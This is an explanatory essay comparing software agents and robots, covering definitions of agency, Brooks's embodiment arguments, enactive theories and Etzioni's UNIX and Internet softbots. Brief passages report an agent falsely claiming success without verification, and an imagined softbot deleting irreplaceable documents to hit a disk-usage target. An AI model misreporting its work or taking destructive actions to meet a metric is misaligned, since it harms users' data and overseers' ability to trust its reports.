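# Software agents and robots: autonomous action in networks, virtual worlds and the physical world

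## What makes a program an agent, and an agent a robot

A software agent is a program that senses a computer environment and acts on it over time towards a goal, choosing its own steps. The environment may be a file system, a network, a database or a game world. A robot is a machine with a physical body that senses its surroundings and acts on them through motors. In the early 1990s, researchers at the University of Washington built software agents that acted by issuing operating system commands, and called them softbots, short for "software robots". Today, software agents built on AI models find and fix bugs across whole codebases, and engineers have begun to use the same kind of model to control robots.

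Researchers disagree about how deeply software agents and robots differ. Some hold that real autonomy needs a physical body. Others answer that a file system is as real an environment as a room. A more recent view is that both kinds of agent work in similar ways but under different conditions. The disagreement matters for safety because people increasingly leave both kinds to work unsupervised, and the harm an agent can do, and the chance of undoing it, depend on what it acts on. A more basic question comes first: how to tell an agent from an ordinary program.

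### A definition and four test cases

By the mid-1990s many people were building agents, but few agreed on what the word meant. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) reviewed ten definitions then in use. One required the agent to reason, another to hold dialogues and negotiate, and a third to act "in the real world", which excludes software. A list of frequently asked questions on the subject left the term undefined.

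Their own proposal starts from what people, most animals, mobile robots and software agents have in common. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", and whose actions affect what it senses later. A software agent's goals count as its own even if a designer put them there, as long as nobody else has to supply its input or use its output for it.

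A payroll program reads hours and rates of pay and writes payslips, which Franklin and Graesser are willing to call sensing and acting. But the payslips do not normally change what the program reads next, so it gets no feedback from its actions. It also does not act over time, because it runs once and then "goes into a coma, waiting to be called again". Franklin and Graesser ask in passing about a payroll program that calls itself on a certain day of the month. That program comes closer to running over time, but it still does not qualify as an agent because it gets no feedback from its payslips.

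A spell checker that someone runs on a finished document typically fails to qualify as an agent for the same reasons. One that does the same task by correcting text as a person types "might well be an agent", because it runs continuously and its corrections alter the text it reads next.

A thermostat counts as an agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition. For years, it reads the temperature, switches the heating, and reads the temperature again after the heating has changed it. It has one or two senses, a single action and very little processing between them. A bacterium also qualifies. Franklin and Graesser accept both results, remarking that "strange things sometimes happen at the extremes".

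Franklin and Graesser's clearest example of a software agent is Sumpy, a program that tidies the file system on UNIX, a family of operating systems that people control with short typed commands. Song (1997), in *Control Structures for Software Agents*, describes how Sumpy frees disk space by compressing and backing up files when the processor has little else to do. It has four layers: one moves through the directories, one compresses files, one backs them up, and one puts the whole program to sleep when the system is busy. Sumpy senses with commands such as `ls`, which lists the files in a directory, and acts with others such as `cd`, which moves it to a different directory. It meets every part of the definition because it is in the file system, runs continuously and has a purpose, and because compressing a file changes what it senses the next time it reaches that file. Franklin and Graesser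 count each layer as an agent in its own right even though one layer can suppress another, just as a person in a lift has lost some freedom of movement but is still autonomous.

In these cases, whether a system counts as an agent depends mostly on feedback and not at all on intelligence. On this definition, the word "agent" describes how a system is connected to its surroundings, not how capable it is.

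### Why a broader definition covers every program

*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's standard textbook on artificial intelligence, defines an agent much less strictly, as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors (called "actuators" in later editions). Franklin and Graesser object that this covers every program ever written. If the environment is whatever supplies the input and receives the output, and if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, then the payroll program is an agent, and so is a program that adds two numbers and stops.

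Russell and Norvig say that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that displays "4" after perceiving "2 + 2 =", but that doing so would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. They treat the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems", and the systems they find interesting have plenty of computing power and hard decisions to make. Franklin and Graesser quote that passage with approval, and expect their own definition to "fail around the edges". The two pairs differ more about how narrow a definition should be than about what agents are. Franklin and Graesser's narrower definition is more useful for comparing software with robots, because it requires a working loop between system and environment, and a reader can check whether that loop exists.

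It also means that, as Franklin and Graesser put it, "systems are agents or not with respect to some environment". A robot whose only sensors are cameras is an agent in a lit room but not in a dark one, where it senses nothing. The same applies to software. On a computer without `ls` and `cd`, Sumpy can neither sense nor act, even though its code is unchanged. Anyone who reports that a system is safe or capable as an agent should therefore name the environment.

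### Kinds of agent, and the quarrel over viruses

Franklin and Graesser classify agents in a tree modelled on biological taxonomy. The top level separates biological, robotic and computational agents, because people in every culture, even very young children, distinguish living things, artefacts and abstract concepts. Computational agents include software agents, which run in operating systems, databases and networks, and artificial-life agents, which run in artificial environments on a screen or in a computer's memory, often until they are eaten in the simulation. Software agents are further divided into those with a specific task, such as Sumpy, those that entertain, and computer viruses.

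Robots also run on software, but the robotic branch can be distinguished from the computational one by how its agents sense and act. In Russell and Norvig's examples, a robot senses with cameras and infrared range finders and acts with motors. A software agent receives keystrokes, file contents and network packets as input, and it acts by displaying things on a screen, writing files and sending packets.

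Some systems are on this border. *Physical AI* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives the example of a traffic-management system that estimates how busy the roads are, changes the signal timing and then measures the new traffic flow. It has no body in the ordinary sense, only detectors and signal controllers spread across a city, yet it moves physical things. A thermostat is in the same position.

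Classifiers disagree about whether viruses are agents. Franklin and Graesser have good reason to include them. A typical virus searches a computer for uninfected files and copies itself into them for as long as it finds more, and every copy changes what the next search finds. In *Building Softbots for UNIX*, Etzioni, Lesh and Segal (1994) expect some people to argue that viruses and even shell scripts (fixed lists of commands) are "degenerate cases" of softbots, and they respond with eight properties that distinguish their own programs. A softbot has explicit goals. It plans, monitors its plan and recovers from failures, and it stores its knowledge in a form that it can use for more than one task. It learns, runs continuously, understands some natural language and cooperates with other agents. It can also move to another machine and copy itself there, an ability it shares with every successful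 virus.

Etzioni and colleagues think a program is usefully described as a softbot to the extent that it has these properties, rather than only if it has all of them, and they admit that the softbots they had built so far had only a few. Franklin and Graesser disagree with them partly because they are looking for the minimum that makes something an agent, which a virus has, while Etzioni and colleagues want to know what makes an agent worth giving orders to. Spafford, in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, raises another possibility, that a virus is a self-replicating organism and so a form of artificial life, which would put it in a neighbouring category. For questions of safety the low threshold seems better, because a virus can damage machines whose owners never asked for it, even though it can't plan or understand anything.

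### Autonomous, unsupervised, and acting for someone else

Discussions of agents often conflate three properties. An agent is autonomous if it chooses its own actions towards a goal instead of following step-by-step instructions. It is unsupervised if no person watches or approves those actions. It may or may not act on behalf of somebody else.

Autonomy and supervision can each occur without the other, but Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is both autonomous and supervised. It decides for itself which commands to run on a programmer's computer. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that its standing instructions include rules on when to ask the user for permission before running a command and describe the folders it may write to. The sandbox, a barrier meant to keep the agent's actions from affecting anything outside, covers only the command-line tool that comes with Codex,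 so tools that the user connects from elsewhere have to supply their own guardrails.

VMattie, another of Song's programs, was autonomous. It gathered seminar information from the organizers, wrote the following week's announcements and mailed them to a list that it kept up to date, "all without the supervision of a human". A payroll program that runs at night in an empty office is also unsupervised, but it is not autonomous.

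Russell and Norvig use "autonomy" in their own sense, in which an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on what it perceives. Their example is the dung beetle, which plugs its nest with a ball of dung. If someone takes the ball away while the beetle is carrying it to the nest, the beetle continues and makes the same plugging movements without it. By that standard an agent gains autonomy by learning, and a program may have almost no autonomy even if it has run unsupervised for twenty years.

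Franklin and Graesser note that "agent" has two everyday meanings, one who acts and one who acts in place of another with permission. An estate agent is an agent in both senses. The second meaning requires the first, so they define only the first. Sumpy satisfies both, since its agenda is to look after somebody's disk. A virus acts, but without the permission of the computer's owner. Permission also raises the question of responsibility, because an agent acting in someone's place may or may not do what that person wanted.

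### How a present-day agent works

Programmers wrote Sumpy's layers by hand, and the softbots relied on a planning algorithm. In most agents built today, a foundation model, which is a large AI model trained on broad data, chooses the actions. The model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it is much like the payroll program, because it runs when called and its output changes nothing that it will read later. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) makes this point in different terms, concluding that a language model is not by itself an agent. It becomes one when engineers surround it with memory, tools and a loop.

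This surrounding software is usually called the harness. In Bolin's account of Codex, the harness puts together a prompt containing the user's request, a list of available tools, the permission rules and the agent's working directory, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request to use a tool, for example to run `ls` and report the output. If it returns a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a final message, and then control passes back to the user.

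A single request can set off hundreds of such tool calls. The model keeps no memory between calls, so each prompt has to include the entire history, which grows with every tool call. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the history gets too long, the harness replaces it with a summary.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) connects this machinery with the older definitions. It defines an agent functionally, as a system that works toward a goal in a closed loop. The agent perceives, tracks the state of the task, decides, acts and adjusts to the outcome. Fixed scripts and single calls to a model are not agents under this definition, because they do not revise what they do as observations change. The paper adds that, in practice, the loop needs both the model and a harness that determines what the model can observe, which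 actions it may take, where it stores its records and how the result is verified. Verification is the part a builder could most easily leave out. According to *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), a system without control mechanisms still acts, but no one can tell whether it did what it claims, and an agent may report a success that never happened.

Codex meets Franklin and Graesser's definition while it works, since it lists files, changes them, and lists them again. It fits the clause about time less neatly, because after its final message it waits for the next request, much like a payroll program. One could say that it is an agent for as long as a task lasts. This objection is minor even when tasks last minutes, and it hardly matters when they last days.

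Some robots now use the same loop. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) defines an agentic robot as one in which agents determine the steps towards a goal, select actions or tools, and monitor progress, without a human specifying every step. After each outcome, the agents continue, gather more information, revise the plan or recover from a failure. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) traces the design to software agents for coding and computer use, and to earlier robots driven by language models.

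### Making room on a disk and on a table

Suppose someone tells both a software agent managing a full disk and a household robot standing at a full table to "make room". The robot has the same equipment as Helix 02, a humanoid system made by the company Figure and described in *Physical AI*.

| | Full disk | Full table |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Commands that report free space and list files with their sizes and dates | Cameras in the head and palms, touch sensors in the fingertips, sensing of the body's own position |
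| Effectors | Commands that compress, move or delete files | Motors in the joints of the body, arms and hands |
| Intended result | More free space, every file still recoverable | Clear surface, every object whole and somewhere sensible |
| Possible bad result | A file that nobody can replace is gone | A glass is in pieces on the floor |

The software agent first checks with the operating system how full the disk is and finds that it is, say, 97 per cent full. It lists the files and picks out candidates, perhaps using a rule like one that Etzioni and colleagues gave their softbot, which was to compress every file larger than ten megabytes that had not changed for more than a week. It issues the commands and checks the disk again. If the figure has dropped far enough, it reports that it has finished. Compressing a file usually requires space for the new copy before the old one is deleted,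 so if the disk is completely full, the first attempt may fail and the agent has to move something elsewhere before it can start.

The robot has a similar problem if every surface within reach is covered. It looks at the table, and a model interprets the scene and the spoken instruction to determine what to move and in which order. A second model turns this into target positions for the joints, 200 times a second. A third, running 1,000 times a second, converts the targets into motor commands and keeps the robot balanced. When the hand closes around a glass and hides it from the head camera, the palm cameras still have it in view, and the fingertips register the force of contact. *Physical AI* observes that an AI system may correctly describe how to pick up a glass and still be unable to estimate its weight or detect that it is slipping.

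Both agents finish by checking the result, but the software agent's check is more reliable. It gets a number from the operating system that is almost certainly right, while the robot has to infer from images and touch whether it has put the glass down on the shelf or only completed the movement. Even a correct number, though, may not measure everything the user cares about. In *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, Etzioni and Weld (1994) imagined a softbot that was told to bring disk use below 90 per cent and did so by deleting irreplaceable documents without a backup.

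## The view that autonomy needs a physical body

Franklin and Graesser's definition does not require an agent's environment to be physical. Many roboticists and some philosophers think this makes it too easy for software to qualify. Some argue that a machine cannot be intelligent without a body. Others argue that a machine is not autonomous unless its continued existence is at stake, because otherwise its purposes are not its own. People often confuse the two claims, but the success of software agents is evidence against only the claim about intelligence.

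### Turing's two machines

Alan Turing compared machines with bodies to machines without them in *Intelligent Machinery*, a paper he wrote in 1948 that was not published until 1970. In his 2011 essay *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks says the 1948 paper mattered more to him than Turing's famous 1950 paper. Brooks, who spent much of his career at MIT, has defended the case for bodies for longer than almost anyone.

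Turing imagined building a robot by replacing every part of a man with machinery, including television cameras, microphones, wheels and "handling servo-mechanisms", while an immense computer controlled the body from a distance. The machine would have to "roam the countryside" to find things out for itself, and Turing warned that the danger to ordinary citizens would be serious. Brooks quotes both remarks in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). Turing thought this was probably the "sure" way to build a thinking machine, but too slow and impractical. He recommended starting with a brain "more or less without a body" and suggested five fields for it: games, learning languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics.

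Turing worried that learning languages depended "rather too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible" for a machine without a body, as Brooks quotes in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991). Some seventy years later, machines without bodies surprised many people with how well they used language.

Turing rejected the robot because 1940s technology was too limited, and Brooks complains that later researchers forgot this. They wrote programs that searched through chess moves or the steps of a proof, and came to treat a limitation of early computers as a principle about thought.

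### Brooks's argument for physical grounding

Brooks also had a practical complaint about earlier robots, which were very slow even in specially prepared rooms where almost nothing moved. Shakey, a robot that the research institute SRI built in the late 1960s, made a model of its surroundings from sensor readings, planned its route inside the model and then carried out the plan. Its successors in the 1970s worked the same way.

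Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, proposed the physical grounding hypothesis as an alternative. It states that an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world through sensors and motors. He wrote that "typed input and output are no longer of interest," which excludes Sumpy and the softbots. A grounded robot barely needs an internal model, because "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so the robot only has to sense it in the right way and often enough.

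Brooks supports the hypothesis with an argument from evolution. Single cells appeared roughly 3.5 billion years ago and the first vertebrates about 550 million years ago, while writing is less than 5,000 years old. Animals that can move around, sense things and stay alive took nearly all of that time to evolve, so Brooks argues that reasoning and language are probably "rather simple" once those abilities exist. The same dates could also mean that progress became fast as soon as symbols arrived, so researchers should start with symbols. Brooks raises this objection himself and answers that robots built on symbols performed worse than his. That was a fair answer in 1990, but it depends entirely on how the robots of the time compared.

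In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks distinguishes situatedness from embodiment. A situated system responds to what is around it now instead of working from a description somebody has supplied. An embodied system has a body and experiences the world directly, so its actions immediately affect what it senses. Situatedness does not obviously require a body. One of Brooks's examples is Pengi, a program that played a video game and kept track of whichever bee was chasing it, whether or not it was the same bee as before.

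Brooks also requires embodiment, for two reasons. First, a program can define the meaning of "glass" in terms of other symbols, and those in terms of still others, without ever reaching anything outside itself. Sensing and acting end this chain of definitions by connecting it to the world, or in Brooks's words, "The world grounds regress." Second, only a system with a body can fully show that it copes with the real world, because it has to deal with every difficulty there.

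In a simulation, researchers decide what the sensors report and how reliably the actions work, and they can easily convince themselves that their choices are realistic. Brooks writes that with a physical robot "there is no room for cheating", by which he means self-delusion, not fraud. In his experience, the puzzles that had seemed to require reasoning rarely came up once a robot was running, while perception and movement, which people had expected to be easy, were major obstacles. He admits in a footnote that researchers can also simplify a physical room for their robot and may find it hard to notice when they have done so. His objection is therefore to simplified environments, and using a physical robot only partly prevents the problem.

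### Herbert and the soda cans

Brooks's own robots used what he called the subsumption architecture, a set of layers that each connect sensing directly to action. In his first robot, Allen, the bottom layer treated every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, so Allen would sit in the middle of a room until someone approached, then scurry away. A second layer sent it in a random direction about every ten seconds, and a third made it look for distant places and head towards them. A higher layer takes control by blocking a lower layer's messages for a fraction of a second and substituting its own. Unless it keeps sending messages, the lower layer takes over again. This design let Brooks's group add new abilities without altering the layers that already worked.

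Herbert, a more ambitious robot, wandered around offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. It had 30 infrared sensors for avoiding obstacles, a laser system for spotting objects shaped like cans, and an arm controlled by 15 separate behaviours. The modules that produced its behaviour did not send each other messages. The can finder drove the robot until its arm was in front of a can. The arm's behaviours monitored the wheels, and the arm began to move when the wheels stopped turning. It searched for the can with its own sensors and lowered the hand until there was a finger on either side. The can then broke an infrared beam between the fingers, which made the hand close, and once the hand had closed the arm drew back. If a person handed Herbert a can, it would grasp the can and retract its arm as usual, because nothing in the program depended on how the can had got there.

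Herbert is good evidence that a machine can act competently in an untidy office with hardly any internal model, but much weaker evidence that intelligence needs a body. The architecture also works without a body, as Sumpy's layers show. Brooks said his hypothesis should be judged by results. In *The Engineering of Physical Grounding* (1993), he proposed a harder test, a nearly humanoid system with moving eyes, hearing, speech and a dextrous arm, to find out whether abstract concepts could be built from patterns of sensing and movement. His group was already working on such a robot, called Cog.

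### Action "in the real world"

Brooks's hypothesis is about intelligence, while a definition that Brustoloni published in 1991 is about autonomous agents. As Franklin and Graesser quote it, they are "systems capable of autonomous, purposeful action in the real world". If "real" means physical, the definition excludes software. It also uses "autonomous" to explain "autonomous", so it relies mainly on the phrase "in the real world" to set these agents apart. It gives no reason why a purposeful change to a bank account should count for less than a purposeful change to a shelf, and Etzioni soon argued that software environments are real too.

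Merely having a physical body can't be what makes a system autonomous. Ziemke (2003), in *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?*, distinguishes six meanings of "embodiment". In the loosest, a system is embodied if it and its environment can disturb each other. This includes software agents, but also a granite outcrop in the Antarctic, because the wind wears it down and it alters the wind's flow. Requiring a physical body rules out software agents but still includes the outcrop, as well as chairs and tables. Brooks's requirement of sensors and motors is stricter, though Ziemke finds it hard to define what makes something a sensor. The strictest meaning, which he calls organismic, limits embodiment to living bodies, and its defenders at least have an explanation of what a body contributes.

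### Whose purposes a machine pursues

Most people who hold this view are enactive theorists, who hold that minds arise from the way living things keep themselves going by acting on their surroundings. A bacterium that swims towards food has a stake in getting there, because without food it falls apart. A machine has no such stake, and its purposes belong to whoever built or uses it. Ziemke traces this contrast to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who argued in the 1920s that machines follow rules that people have built into them. *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?* uses the term "deep embodiment" for the related idea that the body is essential to the mind, not a tool separable from it.

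Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde give the most precise version of this view in *Defining Agency* (2009). They complain that most definitions of an agent, including Franklin and Graesser's, use words such as "sensing" and "goal" without explaining them. They propose three conditions for agency, each necessary and together sufficient.

The first condition is individuality, meaning that a system must distinguish itself from its surroundings instead of relying on an observer to do it. A cell does this by constantly rebuilding its own membrane, but a gas does not, because its container sets its limits.

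The second is interactional asymmetry: the system must be the active source of what happens between it and its environment. It need not supply most of the energy. A gliding bird, for example, supplies hardly any. Barandiaran and colleagues describe the interaction with two equations, $dS/dt = F_Q(S,E)$ and $dE/dt = G_Q(S,E)$, where $S$ is the state of the agent, $E$ is the state of the environment, and $Q$ is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. These two equations treat agent and environment alike. The asymmetry comes from a third, $\Delta p = H_T(S)$, in which the agent's own state changes $p$, a part of $Q$, for some interval $T$. Their example is a diver on a cliff, who uses a few muscle movements to go from standing on rock to falling freely. Someone who slips off the same cliff falls in almost the same way but did not cause the change.

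Normativity, the third condition, requires the system to regulate the interaction according to a norm of its own that it can meet or fail to meet. Parkinson's tremors come from the person's own body but follow no such norm, so they are not actions. A cell's norms come from its fragility, because some conditions keep it going and others destroy it.

Barandiaran and colleagues call a system autonomous if it sustains itself and generates its own norms in this way, which is much more than engineers usually mean by the word.

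### A coding agent and a welding robot

A coding agent on a company's servers fails the individuality condition because it maintains no boundary. It consists of a foundation model that may be serving thousands of other users, a harness, and a record of the task, and engineers decide which of these to count as "the agent". Barandiaran and colleagues also require a network of processes that would each run down if cut off from the others. A stored model doesn't meet this requirement, because it can sit on a disk unchanged for years. A welding robot on the company's production line looks more like an individual because its parts are bolted together, but it does nothing to produce or repair them. Barandiaran and colleagues think that people usually call robots agents only because the robots move as a unit and do something an observer finds useful.

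Both machines do better on asymmetry. When the coding agent opens a file, it changes what will affect it next. A welding robot that uses a sensor to follow a seam adjusts its own contact with the metal, although one that only repeats a fixed path hardly qualifies. Barandiaran and colleagues add in a footnote that the regulation must come from the system as a whole and not from a central controller. A foundation model inside a harness looks very much like a central controller, so it is doubtful that even the coding agent qualifies.

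The coding agent and the robot both clearly fail the normativity condition. The coding agent gets its goals from training and the user's request, and the robot gets its goals from a production engineer. Barandiaran and colleagues rule out systems that only optimize "an externally fixed function". If the robot misses a weld, the manufacturer has a faulty car door, but the robot carries on as before. The coding agent likewise loses nothing when its code doesn't work. Failures during training do change the model, but people designed the procedure that makes those changes, and the changes don't threaten anything the model keeps going.

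Herbert fails for the same reasons as the welding robot. So does a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when its battery is low, since its designers decided when it should turn back. If the enactive argument is sound, it excludes practically every robot as well as today's software agents, so it doesn't support the idea that robots are more autonomous than software agents. Ziemke likewise found that only living things had organismic embodiment so far, though he left open that future machines might acquire it, perhaps through self-repairing materials. Barandiaran and colleagues consider life sufficient for agency but not necessary, and suggest that the processes sustaining each other could be habits or patterns of neural activity.

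One objection is that people do not create their own purposes from nothing. Evolution made them hungry, and their upbringing supplied many of their other goals. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that some norms come from outside, but answer that a person adopts them, succeeds or fails by them, and is affected by the result. Another objection is that people who act against their own survival, such as hunger strikers, are clearly still agents. The theory can allow for this, because what is at stake may be a coherent way of behaving rather than life itself. These replies make the theory more plausible, but they make it harder to explain why a machine with a lasting memory and settled habits could never qualify as an agent.

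Franklin and Graesser hold that a goal can be an agent's own even if a designer put it there. The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters for responsibility. If the enactive theorists are right, an unsupervised software agent always pursues the purposes of other people, who may be its user, its developer, or a stranger whose instructions it came across while working. It is then hard to see how the agent itself could be to blame for the outcome. Lacking purposes of its own would not make the agent any safer, as computer viruses show.

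### The view after language models

In 1991 Brooks wrote that without ongoing perception of the world "everything is random symbols". He has since given up part of that position. In his 2025 essay he writes that large language models succeeded with "none of the long expected grounding in experience in the real world", and that this astonished most researchers, including him. Models that learned mainly from text now write working software. Their grounding may well come from the people who wrote the text, but anyone who defends the original position this way gives up the claim that the machine itself needs a body.

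Brooks now defends a narrower claim, that robots will not learn human dexterity from video alone, because dexterity depends on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 low-threshold touch receptors, around 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University filmed a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. Brooks adds that speech recognition, image labelling and language models relied on methods people had already developed, for other purposes, to capture sound, pictures and words, and that nobody has developed anything comparable for touch.

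The match experiment shows how much a person who learned with touch relies on it, but a machine might still be able to learn some other way. A reader of the essay mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and lives independently. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from what factory work requires. He also described the robot company Figure as relying on video, but Figure's later Helix 02 system has touch sensors in its fingertips, which suggests the company came to agree with him at least in part.

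Other roboticists dispute Brooks's forecast that the first profitable humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. Scientific American reported that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had spoken of a "few-years-away problem" in March 2025. In a late-2025 Deccan Herald profile of Brooks, Pras Velagapudi of Agility Robotics objects that general-purpose robots can be valuable without human-level dexterity. The profile also reports that Brooks still expects that people will not create intelligence artificially for another 300 years. The success of software agents already makes that hard to believe, unless "intelligence" includes manual skill.

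Winfield (2013), in *Robotics has a new kind of Cartesian Dualism*, criticized thinking of a robot as "a robot body with added AI" or the reverse. Many of today's robots follow this pattern, with a language model that plans and separate controllers that move the limbs. If they work well, that would be evidence against Brooks's view that intelligence has to be built from the body upwards.

These results don't bear on the enactive claim, because its conditions don't depend on how well a system performs. A software agent could outdo every human programmer and still have nothing at stake. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) still bases agency on self-maintaining systems, from the simplest protocells to human beings. He argues that in such systems actions replace mere events, and norms replace laws. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, describes a paper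 that instead calls systems "agentive" only if their capabilities "arise from internal organization". By its standard, an agent should also keep learning by updating its own parameters from experience. Most software agents don't meet this second condition, because their models' parameters stay fixed while they work, but engineers could change this without giving them a body.

Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?* (2025), applies the three conditions to combinations of people and machines. She argues that the enactive approach, unlike one based on intentions, can show that a system is an autonomous agent when it contains people but is not itself a person. A programmer and a coding agent working together might then meet conditions that the coding agent alone does not. If so, leaving the coding agent unsupervised would remove the programmer, the only part of the combination with something at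 stake.

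## The view that software is a real environment for agents

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, started the softbots project in 1991 in response to Brooks. As Etzioni recalled in *From AI Methodology to Internet Startup*, Brooks was then recommending physical robots as the sole basis for AI research. Like Brooks, Etzioni wanted to study complete agents in real environments instead of toy problems such as stacking blocks, but he did not accept that a real environment has to be physical.

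### Etzioni's reply to Brooks

In *Intelligence without Robots*, Etzioni (1993) argued that robotics is "neither necessary nor sufficient" as a basis for AI research. It is not necessary because operating systems and databases are also real environments in which a complete agent can work. It is not sufficient because the mechanics of perception and movement get mixed up with, and may even displace, the problems Etzioni considered central to AI, such as planning. A group that spends five years getting a robot to find soda cans may learn very little about planning. Etzioni offered software as a complement to robots, a more modest position than the one he was answering.

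Etzioni and colleagues claim three advantages for software: convenience, realism and focus. Convenience is the easiest to accept, because software agents cost little and take less expertise to build than robots. Another laboratory can also repeat an experiment by copying the program.

Realism is the advantage that matters most in the dispute with Brooks, who distrusted simulations because researchers decide what goes into them. On a university's UNIX system, people log in and out, rename files and connect new machines for their own reasons, not for the agent's benefit. Mistakes also have consequences, since a softbot may delete a file that somebody needed. Much of Brooks's objection therefore doesn't apply to software, but some of it does. Etzioni's group had to describe each UNIX command to their softbot before it could use it, and had described just over forty by the time of their report.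 Although they hadn't built the environment, they chose which parts of it the softbot could reach, much as Brooks admitted that a roboticist can tidy up a room.

Etzioni and colleagues argue that software lets researchers focus by sparing them some hard problems, such as noisy sensors and how to represent liquids and shapes, which Etzioni calls "thorny but peripheral". Brooks thought that dealing with such problems was most of intelligence, so the argument from focus persuades only people who already disagree with him. The argument also leaves out everything an agent would need to know about weight, force and contact to handle a glass safely.

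Software agents avoided perceptual problems more because they used UNIX commands than because they worked in software, and some of these problems came back on the web. The command `ls` returns a list in a predictable format, but a web page is mostly loosely structured text written for people. Doorenbos, Etzioni and Weld, in *A Scalable Comparison-Shopping Agent for the World-Wide Web*, complain that the Web is "less agent-friendly than we might hope". HTML, the markup language of web pages, controls how a page looks but reveals almost nothing about what it means. The researchers had to ask how much of a page an agent could understand, and whether that was enough to be useful.

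### Rodney, the UNIX softbot

The group's first fully working softbot was named Rodney, also Brooks's first name. Its effectors were commands that change something, such as `mv`, which moves or renames a file. Its sensors were commands that report something, such as `pwd`, which gives the current directory. A user could ask Rodney to watch a bulletin board and display any new post containing the word "bicycle", or to keep the files for a joint paper readable by everyone in a group.

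Rodney had four main components. The goal manager received tasks from the user and called the planner when there was something to achieve. The planner worked out which commands to use. The model manager stored descriptions of the commands and what Rodney had recorded about its surroundings. Only the executor dealt directly with the environment, passing commands to UNIX and interpreting the output.

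Printing a file shows how the components divided the work. The goal manager used the planner to find out who the user was and which printer they preferred, and Rodney sent the file there. The goal manager then kept a list of events to watch for, such as the printer running out of paper, and checked them one by one until the job was finished. Etzioni and colleagues put this monitoring in a separate layer because most planners of the time could not handle ongoing tasks or events they had not caused.

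Rodney's main difficulty was incomplete information. No agent can have the name of every file on every machine connected to the Internet, and the information it does have soon goes out of date. Rodney's planner therefore treated each statement about the system as true, false or unknown. It also distinguished between the changes a command makes and the information it returns. For example, `compress` changes a file, while `wc` counts a file's words without changing it, giving the planner a number it could not have had beforehand.

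This distinction prevented a harmful kind of mistake. Suppose a user wants Rodney to find a file named "core-dump" and delete it. A planner that only looks for ways to make a statement true could rename somebody's paper "core-dump", and Rodney would then delete the paper. Etzioni and colleagues added a label, "find-out", for goals that Rodney had to achieve by looking, without changing the thing in question. A second label, "hands-off", marked what Rodney had to leave unchanged. The group later proposed more general rules against damage.

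A planner that lacks information can prepare for every possibility, assume an answer and replan if it is wrong, or pause planning to find out. Preparing for every possibility is hard when the possibilities are unknown, as on a remote machine whose directories the agent has never seen. Assuming an answer makes no sense if the task is to find out where a file is. Etzioni and colleagues chose the third option, mixing planning with acting.

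In each round, the planner could first execute one or more steps of the unfinished plan. It then picked a goal that the plan did not yet achieve, listed the ways of achieving it, tried one and kept the rest in reserve. If `ls` revealed new files, they became new options. If a command failed, or worked without achieving its purpose, the planner went back to the most recent choice and tried something else.

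Rodney's planner was adapted from an algorithm called SNLP, which is guaranteed to find a plan if one exists and to produce only plans that work. Etzioni and colleagues admit that executing steps during planning "plays havoc with these formal properties". The planner can safely drop a step it was only considering, but if it drops one it has already executed, the files may have changed.

### What the builders wanted a softbot to be

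The eight properties that were supposed to separate softbots from viruses and scripts also describe what Etzioni and colleagues hoped to build.

| Property | What it involved |
|---|---|
| Explicit goals | A person programs the softbot by giving it goals, and it does not merely follow built-in instincts, as they thought Brooks's robots did |
| Planning, execution and recovery | It combines known actions into a sequence, carries them out, monitors progress and tries to recover from unexpected failures |
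| Declarative knowledge | It stores facts separately from any one procedure, so that several tasks can use the same fact |
| Learning | It picks up new commands, the locations of files and the preferences of the people it works with |
| Continuous operation | It has to survive, coexist with other agents and stay productive over time |
| Natural language | It reads material written for people, such as the UNIX manual |
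| Communication and cooperation | It deals with people and other softbots when its goals depend on them |
| Mobility and cloning | It logs in to another machine, copies itself there and starts the copy |

A robot could in principle have the first seven. Only mobility and cloning require the agent to be software, and the builders pointed out that hardware can't clone itself. They presented cloning as an advantage and wrote that they would like to clone whole softbots, but it also makes a harmful program hard to remove.

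Etzioni and colleagues also distinguish softbots from the UNIX Consultant, an earlier system that answered beginners' questions in English. When a user asked whether `rn` was the command for renaming files, it replied that `rn` was for reading news and that `mv` was the command they wanted. It refused to explain how to crash the system. But it could not execute commands, so they class it as a sophisticated interface rather than a softbot. The difference also matters for safety, because a mistaken plan from Rodney could take effect immediately, while a mistaken answer from the UNIX Consultant did no damage until somebody typed it in.

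### The Internet Softbot

By 1994 the group had extended the design from UNIX to the Internet. Etzioni and Weld describe an Internet Softbot whose effectors included `ftp` for transferring files, `telnet` for using remote machines, and electronic mail. Its sensors included search services of the period, such as `archie`, `gopher` and `netfind`. Users described what they wanted in a form, and the softbot decided which services to use and in what order.

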